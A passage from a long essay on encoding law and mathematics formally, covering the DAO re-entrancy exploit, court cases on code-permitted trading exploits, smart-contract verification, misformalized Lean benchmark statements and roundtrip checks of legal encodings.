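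Translating each question several times reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, so many of the errors came from a model's translation of questions and answers into logic. This method cannot catch a mistake in the encoded policy, because every translation relies on the same policy. An and colleagues therefore had a person spend several hours correcting the Ryanair encoding. For example, the policy did not make clear whether passengers who travelled on a flight delayed by five hours could still claim a refund. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers that the system approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. But only 18 of the questions should not have been approved, and zero errors in 18 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15 per cent.

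Other systems use formal rules in looser ways. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a language model only to answer narrow questions about a document, and determines compliance by logic. Before encoding a rule, however, it rewrites the rule to capture the harm behind the wording, so the verdict applies to the rewritten rule. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) used the Amazon method to formalize American accounting standards and securities rules, then put the formulas into a language model's instructions as guidance. The resulting financial agent answered 94.7 per cent of test questions correctly, and the rules accounted for 4.3 percentage points of that. Although the V in the name stands for "verified", no solver checks the answers, so they come without a proof.

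## Smart contracts and the DAO exploit

A proof of compliance holds only if the encoding is faithful to the law. Private parties can try to make this true by definition, by agreeing that the code is the contract and that no other text counts, so that nothing has to be translated. The best-known attempt is The DAO, an investment fund that lost almost a third of its money in June 2016, when somebody used its code in a way its developers had not foreseen.

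The fund consisted of smart contracts. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers copy and update under common rules. The DAO Model Law, a proposed statute for organisations of this kind, defines it as a set of predefined and deterministic instructions that the network's computers execute once certain conditions hold. If two people bet on a football match, for example, each can send 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to a program that will pay all 20 to the winner. Neither has to trust the other or sue for the money, because the program holds it. They still depend on whoever reports the score, since the program would pay the wrong person if the report were false.

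### Two meanings of "code is law"

The phrase dates from at least 1999, when *The Code Is the Law*, a column in Tech Insider, urged people who care about liberty and privacy to watch what software companies build as well as what Congress passes. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000) explains that software and hardware regulate people because they set the terms on which people live online. A website for adults could check a visitor's age through a certificate that reveals only that she is over 18, or through one that also reveals her name, address and profession. Programmers choose between these designs, and their choice affects her privacy as much as a statute might.

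Lessig was describing how code works, and it worried him. He wanted citizens to help make the choice and to test code against constitutional values, as courts test the laws of Congress.

Many people in the blockchain community later used the phrase "code is law" as a norm, meaning that anything a smart contract allows is permitted and that its users have accepted the result in advance. This differs from Lessig's claim, as the example of a burglar picking a lock shows. Lessig's claim fits the example because the lock regulated who could enter, though badly. The normative claim implies that the burglar had permission to enter because the lock opened.

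### The fund and its terms

DAO stands for "decentralized autonomous organization", a term with several competing definitions according to Hassan and De Filippi's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2021). The fund called The DAO had no managers in the usual sense. Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote its code. Investors sent ether to the contract and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance and share in any profits. JD Supra (2017) puts the amount raised at about $150 million. The DAO Wiki, maintained by the project's supporters, gives a balance of 11.7 million ether, then worth about $162 million. That was roughly a seventh of all ether in existence.

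The designers worried that a majority of token holders could vote to pay the whole fund to themselves. They therefore let any holder who disagreed with the majority "split", moving her share of the ether into a new "child" fund with the same rules.

The fund's website described all this in English, but under its terms the descriptions were for educational purposes only, and the code controlled if the two conflicted. The terms were not purely code, since the clause that gave the code priority was itself in English. The copy of the source file on GitHub also contains the standard free-software notice that the program comes without any warranty, including one of fitness for a particular purpose. A court would consider both texts, although neither affects how Ethereum runs the program.

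### Paying before updating

The flaw is easiest to see in a simplified fund with a single function for withdrawing money:

```
function withdraw():
    amount = balance[caller]
    pay(caller, amount)
    balance[caller] = 0
```

The function looks up how much the caller owns, pays it out and then sets the caller's balance to zero. This works for an ordinary account. But on Ethereum the caller can be another smart contract, and a contract can run code of its own whenever it receives ether. An attacker writes one with this instruction:

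```
on receiving ether:
    if the fund still holds 10 ether:
        fund.withdraw()
```

Suppose the fund holds 100 ether, of which 60 belong to Ann, 30 to Ben and 10 to the attacker. The attacker's contract calls `withdraw` once. The fund pays 10 ether, and the payment starts the attacker's code, which calls `withdraw` again before the first call has reached its last line. The attacker's recorded balance is still 10, so the fund pays another 10.

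| Call | Attacker's recorded balance | Payment | Ether left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| … | 10 | 10 | … |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

After the tenth payment, the attacker's code stops. The ten calls reach their last line only then, and each sets the attacker's balance to zero. Ann and Ben still have recorded balances of 60 and 30, but the fund is empty. Programmers call this flaw re-entrancy. Swapping the last two lines removes it, because the attacker's balance would already be zero at the second call, which would then pay nothing.

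When a holder split from the DAO, its code moved her share of the ether into a child fund, paid any reward she had earned, and only then cancelled her tokens. The attacker's contract used the reward payment to start the split again, so each pass moved the same share into the child fund once more. Five days before the attack, one of Slock.it's founders wrote publicly about a flaw of this kind in the reward payments, but assured investors that their money was safe because the reward account was empty. He had not noticed that the same payment also occurred during a split.

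On 17 June 2016 the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million. The DAO's rules locked the ether in a child fund for several weeks.

### The fork

The lock gave the Ethereum community time to debate its response. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of reach of imitators. Developers first proposed that the network ignore transactions from the attacker's fund, but dropped the idea after other programmers showed that it would let anyone clog the network cheaply. The remaining option was a hard fork, a rule change that causes computers still running the old software to reject new blocks of transactions, so everyone who runs a computer on the network has to choose which rules to follow.

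The proposed fork changed a few ledger entries to move the ether held by The DAO and its child funds to a new contract, whose only function paid token holders one ether for every 100 tokens. On 20 July 2016 most of the network adopted it. A minority kept running the old software, and their ledger, on which the attacker still held the ether, became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

Every computer on the network had executed the contract exactly as Slock.it had written it, and the terms gave that result priority over any description of the contract. Still, most of the network's users acted as if the attacker had taken something that was not his. They could think so only if they had in mind an agreement that differed from the code, under which a holder who leaves takes her own share once. Nobody had written that agreement down as binding. People had inferred it from the website,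 the word "split" and what an investment fund normally does.

The vote is weaker evidence for this than its result suggests. Supporters of the fork held about 87 per cent of the ether counted in an online poll, but the poll counted only about 5 per cent of all ether. Many voters also owned DAO tokens and wanted their money back. Some people may have accepted that the attacker had followed the terms and supported the refund anyway, to protect a young currency from a thief who would own 4 per cent of it.

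### Those who stayed

The users of Ethereum Classic thought the fork was the real breach. Investors had accepted terms that put the code first, and anyone could read the code. If the code was a bad bargain for the investors, they should bear the loss, like people who sign a paper contract without reading it. An open letter that claimed to come from the attacker made the same argument and presented the split as a legitimate feature of the fund. Its digital signature was invalid, so anyone could have written it.

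They also argued that a blockchain's users can rely on a smart contract because no bank, government or majority can reverse it. Once a majority has reversed one transaction, every contract has an unwritten exception for results that enough people dislike, and nobody knows in advance where that exception applies. Later events gave this argument some support. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many Ethereum wallets relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. The ether's owners asked for a similar rescue and did not get one. More recently Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain, forked to recover $9 million from a hack of the trading service Balancer, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. In Kaplow's terms, the community had replaced a rule with a standard, and it had no court to apply the standard consistently.

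This position is consistent, and it closes the specification gap between code and contract. But it required investors to understand a program that a founder of the company behind it had publicly misjudged. If the people who wrote it could not predict what the contract would do, it is hard to see in what sense thousands of buyers had agreed to it.

### What courts do with a clause that defers to code

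Two parties can agree that a machine's output will bind them, and the Court of Appeal of Singapore largely enforced such an agreement in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Because of an oversight, a trading platform's software had sold one party's bitcoin for ether at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed the trades the next day. Its written terms said that completed trades were irreversible, so the court held that the platform had broken its contract. The majority first looked beyond the code and asked whether the programmer on the winning side had known, when he wrote his program, that the other side would be trading under a mistake. It found that he had not, but a different finding could have changed the outcome.

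Hinkes (2021) studied how blockchain ventures try to make code final. He thinks that without major legal reform, no technique in code or law is likely to prevent a lawsuit over a smart contract's outcome. In his view, clauses like The DAO's discourage lawsuits by making them more expensive and offering cheaper alternatives, which may be enough to make the code final in all but a narrow set of circumstances. Those circumstances would include the largest losses, for which people are willing to pay lawyers.

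Public law leaves the parties less choice. In July 2017 the American securities regulator, the SEC (2017), reported on its investigation of The DAO. It brought no charges but concluded that the tokens were securities, because buyers had invested money expecting profits from other people's work. The seller of a security normally has to register the sale or qualify for an exemption. The DAO Wiki carried a disclaimer that the tokens were not an ownership stake in any company in any jurisdiction, but the regulator looked at the economic facts "regardless of the terminology or technology used". A smart contract can therefore at most replace the private agreement among its users, and an encoding of securities law used to check compliance still has to describe the contract.

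### "Borrow"

Defendants in American fraud trials have also argued that an act the code permits cannot be a crime. Avraham Eisenberg made this argument after he took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading platform built on smart contracts, in October 2022. The platform lent money against collateral, which it valued at market prices. Eisenberg traded with himself and bought the platform's token, MNGO, on other exchanges to push up the token's price. Suppose a trader's collateral is really worth $5 million and he raises its price twentyfold. The program then values it at $100 million and lends accordingly. When the price falls back, he keeps the loan and the other users are left with the collateral.

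A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned the verdict. He set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of the third charge, wire fraud, because that crime requires a materially false statement and he found none. Mango had no terms of service, and no evidence showed that pressing its "borrow" button was a promise to repay. The platform itself had measured the collateral, so Eisenberg had not misstated its value.

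Prosecutors appealed, and in a December 2025 brief described by DL News, they argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes repaying, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they had repaid. They also argue that, because people paused the platform after the attack, it was no more autonomous than the software a bank uses to approve loans. The dispute is thus partly about the meaning of an English word on a button, although replacing English text with code was supposed to prevent such disputes.

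The American law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. What Mango's software allowed was irrelevant to those trades.

### Lures for trading bots

The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023, at the expense of other people's trading programs. These programs watch for someone about to make a large purchase on Ethereum, buy just before it and sell just after it at the higher price. The practice is called sandwiching. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, a German report on the case, explains how the brothers turned it against the bots:

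1. They announced eight large purchases as lures, timed for a moment when it was their own computer's turn to publish the next block. The bots prepared to buy first and sell afterwards.
2. An intermediary called a relay kept the contents of the planned block secret until the publisher signed a commitment to publish it unchanged. The brothers sent a deliberately faulty signature. The relay did not check it properly and revealed the contents.
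3. The Ethereum network did check the signature and rejected the block, so the brothers could publish another one. They left the bots' purchases in place and replaced their own with large sales of the same tokens.

The bots paid inflated prices for tokens that were almost worthless a moment later. The brothers lost one ether (about $1,800 at the time, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*) for signing two blocks.

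Their first trial ended in November 2025 with a hung jury. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them, relying partly on the Eisenberg ruling. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), she found that the lures promised the bots nothing and that prosecutors had not shown that the signature was a promise to publish a valid block. It could equally be a commitment to publish the block or pay the penalty, which is how Holmes's bad man would read any legal duty. She distinguished regulated markets, where placing orders one intends to cancel can be fraud because the exchange's rules forbid it.

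Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". But she did not hold that whatever the code permits is lawful. She left open whether the brothers' conduct was moral and whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not charged them under. Both judges looked for a false statement and noted that the platforms had no binding terms in ordinary language. A few sentences of such terms might have changed the result.

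Only Eisenberg's acquittal can be reversed on appeal, because reversal would restore the jury's verdict. Steptoe, writing ten days after Judge Clarke's ruling, still treats Eisenberg's acquittal as good authority. The brothers' jury reached no verdict, and the Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal in that situation.

An AI agent that trades on such platforms should therefore not treat a successful transaction as evidence that the transaction is lawful. Steptoe expects the same uncertainty with autonomous agents, whose customs may not fit existing offences either.

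### Proving properties of smart contracts

The DAO exploit also encouraged research on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a specification. Smart contracts suit it well because they are short, hold large sums, and often cannot be changed after release. The compiler for Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, includes a checker that passes a programmer's assertions to solvers such as Z3. In 2020 the company Runtime Verification proved that the contract in which Ethereum's validators make their deposits, which has since received tens of millions of ether, matches its specification. The company worked on the compiled instructions that the network runs, and found bugs in a compiler as a result.

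Verifying a contract means proving that its code meets a separate standard, so anyone who does it has given up the idea that the code is its own standard. Choosing the separate standard is difficult. For the simplified fund above, one might try to prove that a caller's recorded balance is zero after every withdrawal. The flawed code has this property, because even the attacker ends with a balance of zero after taking 100 ether. A better choice is to prove that the recorded balances never add up to more than the ether in the fund. The flawed code fails this test, since Ann and Ben have records for 90 ether and the fund has none. The second property is easy to think of after the theft, but a verifier has to think of it beforehand.

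A correct theorem about the trading contract Uniswap did not cover one of its vulnerabilities. The contract's first version held a pool of ether and a pool of some token, and set prices so that the product of the two amounts stayed constant. In 2018 Runtime Verification analysed this formula and proved that no trade lowers the product, even after rounding. The theorem treats each trade as a single step, but the program paid out ether before it collected the tokens. Some tokens notify their owner just before a transfer, which lets the owner start another trade between the two steps.

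Suppose the pool holds 100 ether and 100 tokens, so the product is 10,000, and ignore the trading fee. Someone who makes two sales of 50 tokens in sequence receives 33.3 ether and then 16.7, for a total of 50. If she starts the second sale before the first finishes, the program has already paid out 33.3 ether but still counts only 100 tokens in the pool. It therefore pays 22.2 ether for the second 50 tokens, for a total of 55.6. The pool then holds 44.4 ether and 200 tokens, and the product has fallen to about 8,900.

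In April 2020 an attacker used this method to take more than $200,000 from a Uniswap pool. Auditors at Consensys Diligence had described the weakness more than a year earlier, after reading the code with such tokens in mind. Uniswap's developers could not change the contract, so they added a re-entry lock to the next version.

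## How formalizations are checked in mathematics and in law

In mathematics, a program can settle only whether a proof is valid, not whether the statement it proves is the one people meant. Mathematicians often get the statement wrong. For example, Runtime Verification's theorem about Uniswap was correct, but it described a trade that happens in one step, and the real program took two. Heydari and Leowald want to use the checking methods of formal mathematics in law. The objection that autoformalization has a ground truth (an accepted correct answer to check a translation against) in mathematics but not in law confuses the validity of a proof with the accuracy of its statement. Parts of the law also have answers as definite as any in arithmetic.

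### Whether the proof is valid

*Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta 2026) uses the example of a small theorem that if a and c are odd integers, then ab + bc is even for every integer b. On paper, the proof takes three steps: ab + bc equals b(a + c), the sum of two odd numbers is even, and any multiple of an even number is even.

Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. One of the kernel's rules is that if f is a proof of "if A, then B" and p is a proof of A, then f applied to p is a proof of B. The kernel uses a short list of such rules to work out which statement the whole proof establishes, then compares it with the theorem. If this proof had applied a lemma about two even numbers to a and c, which are odd, the types would not match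 and the kernel would reject the proof.

Errors can still arise outside Lean's kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a search command report success although no theorem had passed the kernel's check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had this fault. A file can also contain an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or the placeholder `sorry`, which stands for a missing proof. These problems can be caught automatically because Lean can list everything that a theorem assumes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements from Google DeepMind and outside contributors, accepts a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

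Computers can check formal proofs much faster than referees can read mathematics. When OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with Lean proofs that left no step unproved, according to Quartz (2026). In October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Refereeing 722 manuscripts would probably take years, but anyone with a computer can recheck the formal proofs.

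### When the statement is wrong

A valid proof is of little use if the formal statement it proves mistranslates the original, and such errors are common. miniF2F, a standard benchmark for programs that prove theorems, contains 488 competition problems, each in English and in Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports discrepancies between the two versions in more than half of the problems. Sixteen were impossible to prove as stated. Others were much easier than the original, for example because the formal version covered only non-negative numbers or contained the answer that contestants had to find. One pair of models, which translated the English problems and then proved the translations, succeeded on 77.5 per cent of the test problems. The score fell to 49.2 per cent when Ospanov and colleagues gave no credit for proofs of greatly simplified versions.

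Some mistakes come from Lean conventions that differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, any number divided by zero is zero, and so is 2 − 3 if both are natural numbers. Problem 480 on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős asks whether every infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1 has infinitely many pairs m and n with |xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5·n). The Lean version required m to differ from 0, when it should have required this of n. With n = 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/0, which Lean also counts as 0, so the inequality holds for every m. The mathematician John Baez reported that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found this trivial proof.

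Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 such errors in the collection. In 252 cases the source was clear and the translation was wrong. For example, one definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + x + 1. But in Lean, every polynomial also has a coefficient of 0 for each higher power of x, and 0 is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition. Another 23 errors arose because the source omitted a convention that specialists take for granted, and 16 because the source was wrong. A later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Only three of these were weaker than intended, while four could not be proved at all and seven had a slightly different meaning.

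Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 is harder to classify. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, announced it on a forum for Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Boris Alexeev, who had run the program and believed that the formal statement was faithful to the conjecture on the problem website, and even somewhat stronger. It also quotes Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Both can be right, because the formal statement could match the published wording even if that wording did not match what Erdős had in mind. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count the case as a misformalization, so they judge the formal statement by what Erdős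 intended. Someone encoding Fuller's statute on sleeping in railway stations must also choose between the wording and the intention.

One precaution is to write the statement by hand, as Alexeev did for another Erdős problem to guard against AI exploits, according to FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. Having other people write the statement before anyone has a proof is better still. In 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for a proof of any one of four statements about them, and OpenAI claimed to have proved the two on which a smooth flow can break down. Its Lean theorem uses the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only technical matters such as names and notation.

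The two Clay statements on breakdown allow an outside force to act on the fluid, while the two on smoothness set that force to zero. A proof of breakdown under a force therefore matches the official wording but doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without one. Mathematicians will have to decide how much of the original question remains, and the kernel cannot help with that decision.

### No automatic test of meaning

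Ranta explains that a program cannot certify that a formalization matches an informal statement, because informal language has no formal definition. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish semantic equivalence, which a translator aims for, from a validation criterion, which is a computable approximation of it.

Formal versions of a statement can be compared with one another, but proving two of them logically equivalent does not show that they mean the same thing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, asked GPT-4 to formalize "the product of 0.666… and 6 is 4". Some attempts used 0.66 for the repeating decimal, which gives 3.96, and others correctly used 2/3. A prover can show that two correct attempts are equivalent, but it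 can also show that a correct attempt is equivalent to "4 = 4", because any two statements it can prove imply each other.

Li and colleagues therefore also translate each attempt back into English and measure how closely it resembles the original. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *KELPS* that translating back loses some of the meaning and adds measurement errors. Ranta proposes doing the back-translation with fixed grammatical rules instead of a language model, so that a mathematician can read a reliable English version without knowing Lean, though the mathematician must still compare it with the original.

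Language models are still poor judges of translations. An automated judge rated about 97 per cent of one model's translations of miniF2F as correct, while Ospanov and colleagues read them and accepted about 66 per cent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested models as auditors on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) used two AI reviewers to examine each of 200 formal statements. One compared the statement with its source clause by clause, and the other tried to prove or refute it through loopholes. After repairs, 139 statements passed both reviews and the rest had minor problems. These reviews are useful but less certain than a kernel's check.

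Ambiguous text is even harder to check because it may have several faithful translations. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) resolve this in software by finding an input on which two candidate translations differ and asking the programmer which result she intended. For a rule about inserting an item into a list, the candidates might differ only when the item is empty. Lawyers could use the same method on a contract while both parties are still negotiating. With a statute, there is nobody to ask, because the legislature has finished its work and its members may have meant different things.

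On Lean's public leaderboard, a program verifies solutions, but new problems go through a separate review before they are accepted. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, requires formal proofs but still lists misformalized conjectures as a risk.

### Why the gap is smaller in mathematics

Mathematicians share their definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains a single definition of a prime number, and thousands of theorems depend on it. If it were wrong, some of those theorems would be false and their proofs would fail. Legal definitions often apply to a single act, as "father" did in the British Nationality Act, so an encoder has to define the terms again for each act. Research mathematics has this problem to a lesser degree. *Formal Conjectures* needed 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked.

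A wrong mathematical definition also has consequences that anyone can test. Asking Lean whether x² + x + 1 satisfies the faulty definition of polynomials with odd coefficients is enough to expose the error. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements of this kind, and its maintainers regularly run a theorem prover that tries to prove and disprove everything in the collection. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a benchmark problem that gave the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, so the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. With x and u swapped, x = 1, u = 2 and y = 4, and both sides are 16. An encoder can test a legal rule on examples too, but only if someone already knows the right legal answer, as Sergot and colleagues did for the foundling.

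Mathematicians stop defending the old version once someone finds such a counterexample. Repeated attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 showed that the published question lacked several hypotheses, and the wording now includes them. But a lawyer who loses an argument about the scope of Article 5 of the AI Act can reasonably keep her view until a court rules, and sometimes afterwards.

The meaning of a formal mathematical statement can also be fixed permanently. Library updates can change what a statement means, so *Formal Conjectures* publishes frozen versions, and a theorem that holds for a frozen version will always hold for it. An encoder can freeze the text of a statute in the same way, but not its interpretation. Courts usually treat a new reading as what the law meant all along, so a ruling in 2026 can make conduct from 2023 unlawful even if the encoding matched every ruling available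 in 2023.

### Partial answers in law

Nobody can look up the right answer to an open legal question. A court decides the question only if somebody brings a dispute, normally long after the conduct, and its answer addresses the facts of that dispute. Several other sources provide answers earlier or in greater number, but with less authority.

Decided cases are the most authoritative source of test answers. An encoder can enter the facts that the court found and check whether the program reaches the same result. But decisions cover few of the possible situations. A provision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of facts, and 30 decisions settle at most 30 of them directly. Lawyers extend decisions to similar facts by reasoning from precedent, which again raises the question of which similarities matter. A higher court can also overturn the answer. The High Court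 ruled on Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit case in 2019, and the Court of Appeal rejected its reading of the regulations in 2020. Between the two rulings, a test based on her case would have marked a faithful encoding as wrong.

Official guidance covers many more situations, because agencies publish it in advance and write it for ordinary cases. It is good evidence of how the agency will act, which is often what a person needs to know. It is weaker evidence of the law, because the agency is usually a party to disputes over what the law means. An encoding that passed every test against Centrelink's internal policy on payslips would still have produced unlawful debts. In the United States, guidance has carried less weight since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, because judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

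Worked examples in regulations are the closest legal equivalent to a mathematician's test statements, since the lawmaker supplies both the facts and the answer. American taxpayers can exclude some of the profit from selling a home if they used it as their main residence for at least two of the five years before the sale. Short temporary absences count as use. In one example in the Treasury regulations, a man owned his house for 25 months and spent two of them away on holiday each summer. He qualifies, although he was there for only 21 months. In another, a professor who lived in his house for 17 months and spent a further year abroad on sabbatical does not qualify. An encoding that gives any other result in these two cases is wrong. The examples don't settle the case of someone who was away for six months, so the encoder has to use judgment.

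Examples can also conflict with the rule they illustrate. The British Consumer Credit Act 1974 included a schedule of examples, and section 188 provided that the Act's other provisions prevailed in a conflict. Someone encoding the Act who found a mismatch between the program and an example would have had to work out which was wrong.

Expert panels can answer legal questions before anyone acts, including questions that no court or agency has considered. If ten lawyers work independently and all agree that a lorry is a vehicle, their answer is good enough to rely on. If they split seven to three on whether a delivery robot is a vehicle, the split is a useful estimate of the uncertainty, but the majority has no power to make its answer correct. Shared habits can also lead a panel to agree on a mistake, as when all five law students who encoded "undue hardship" made the test too strict. Researchers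 can avoid splits by changing the question. The SARA benchmark, for example, has clear answers partly because its creators edited the tax statutes it covers.

### Arithmetic and enacted formulas

Encodings of much of tax law can be checked without these substitutes. The German Income Tax Act gives the tax schedule as a set of formulas. For 2025, the tax on an income between €12,097 and €17,443 is (932.30·y + 1,400)·y, where y is the income above €12,096 divided by 10,000. The act also requires rounding down to whole euros, so encoders don't have to choose a rounding rule. For a taxable income of €15,000, y is 0.2904 and the tax is €485. A program that returns €486 is wrong in the same sense as one that adds incorrectly, and lawyers would not dispute this.

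Calculations that follow a statutory formula are the strongest reply to the claim that law has no ground truth, and agencies carry out many of them every day. But the formula's inputs can still be disputed. "Taxable income" depends on hundreds of other provisions, some of which contain open terms, such as whether an expense was for work. An encoder can test the calculation exhaustively and leave the disputed classifications as input predicates. In the IBM experiment, known answers to tax questions revealed a fault that four models shared, which suggests that errors in the calculation are then as easy to find as errors in a mathematical benchmark.

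A legislature could go further and enact an encoding as the law itself. The program would then match the law by definition, much as The DAO's terms made its code the contract, though a statute has far more authority than those terms. The German formula is a small example. Courts would still have work to do, for at least three reasons.

Even if the park formula were enacted, a judge would still have to apply the words that remain in it, for example by deciding whether the robot is a vehicle.

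Enacted formulas are also subject to higher law. Although tax offices had calculated income tax correctly under the enacted formula, the German Federal Constitutional Court held in 1992 that the formula's basic allowance was too low, because the state may not tax the income that people need for a minimum standard of living.

Courts sometimes correct legislatures' drafting mistakes. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords read missing words into a British statute on appeals because a literal reading would have removed a right of appeal that Parliament had plainly not meant to abolish. Before a court does this, it must be sure what the provision was for, that a drafting mistake defeated that purpose, and what Parliament would have enacted had it noticed the mistake. A program enacted as law with a misplaced bracket could meet all three conditions, and the court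 would then apply a rule that differs from the code.

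## Testing an encoding without a correct answer to compare it with

Most provisions have no enacted formula and few court decisions about them, so there is usually no authoritative answer to check an encoding against. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of error, such as a formula that changes when a model translates the same rule again, or an encoded rule that can never apply.

### Translating there and back

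Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a language model encode a rule as a formula, translate the formula back into English, and encode that English as a second formula. The solver Z3 searches for a case in which the two formulas give different answers. If it finds one, a model decides which of the three translations went wrong first, then redoes that translation and any that follow. The loop runs at most three times. The method doesn't need a correct encoding, but someone has to prepare a shared vocabulary, which ran to almost 200 predicates.

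The test covered 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. As a separate check on meaning, a small language model compared each original rule with its English back-translation. A rule counted as having drifted if the model classified the two as contradictory or unrelated.

| Rules | Model | Pass at first | Pass after repair | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules |
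|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

After repair, failing rules had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as passing ones. GPT-5.2 was weak at locating faults and attributed them to the first translation in 83 per cent of its attempts on traffic rules and 97 per cent on wildlife rules. When Claude located the faults and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the pass rates rose to 90.7 and 94.7 per cent respectively.

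A pass is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the second and third translations never use the original text. Suppose a model reads "No vehicles in the park" as a ban on anything that carries passengers, and writes B ↔ (C ∧ P), where C means "it carries passengers". The back-translation is "Nothing that carries passengers may enter the park", which encodes to B ↔ (C ∧ P) again. The formulas match, so the rule passes and the encoding lets the delivery robot cross. The same thing happens if the first encoding omits an exception for ambulances. Better translators make this worse, because accurate second and third translations reproduce any mistake in the first. The check mainly detects rules that a model translates inconsistently, which are often but not always the rules it gets wrong.

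The repair rates need similar caution, because redoing the second or third translation does not change the first encoding, which is the one somebody would actually use. On the traffic rules, Claude attributed the failure to one of these later translations about three quarters of the time, so much of the rise from 45 to 85 per cent may reflect fewer false alarms rather than better encodings. A small human check also suggests that many failures are false alarms. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's encodings without seeing the solver's verdicts, and found that 13 of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. Even if the solver's verdicts were unrelated to faithfulness, at least three of those four would fall among the failing encodings about one time in five.

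Comparing the back-translation with the original text fills part of the gap. For Java programs, Liu and colleagues have a model check that every clause in one version has a counterpart in the other. With a fairly small model, this check and tests on the program raised the proportion of correct translations among those returned from 75 to 91.6 per cent on one dataset. For the byelaw, the check would compare "vehicles" with "anything that carries passengers". A lawyer would notice the difference at once, but a model that had made the mistake might well accept it.

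Amrollahi and colleagues also found 26 rules that no repair method could fix. Typical causes were conditions that mix "and" with "or", exceptions, thresholds that depend on another condition, and concepts missing from the vocabulary. A reviewer with limited time could start with these kinds of rules.

### Encoding the same rule several times

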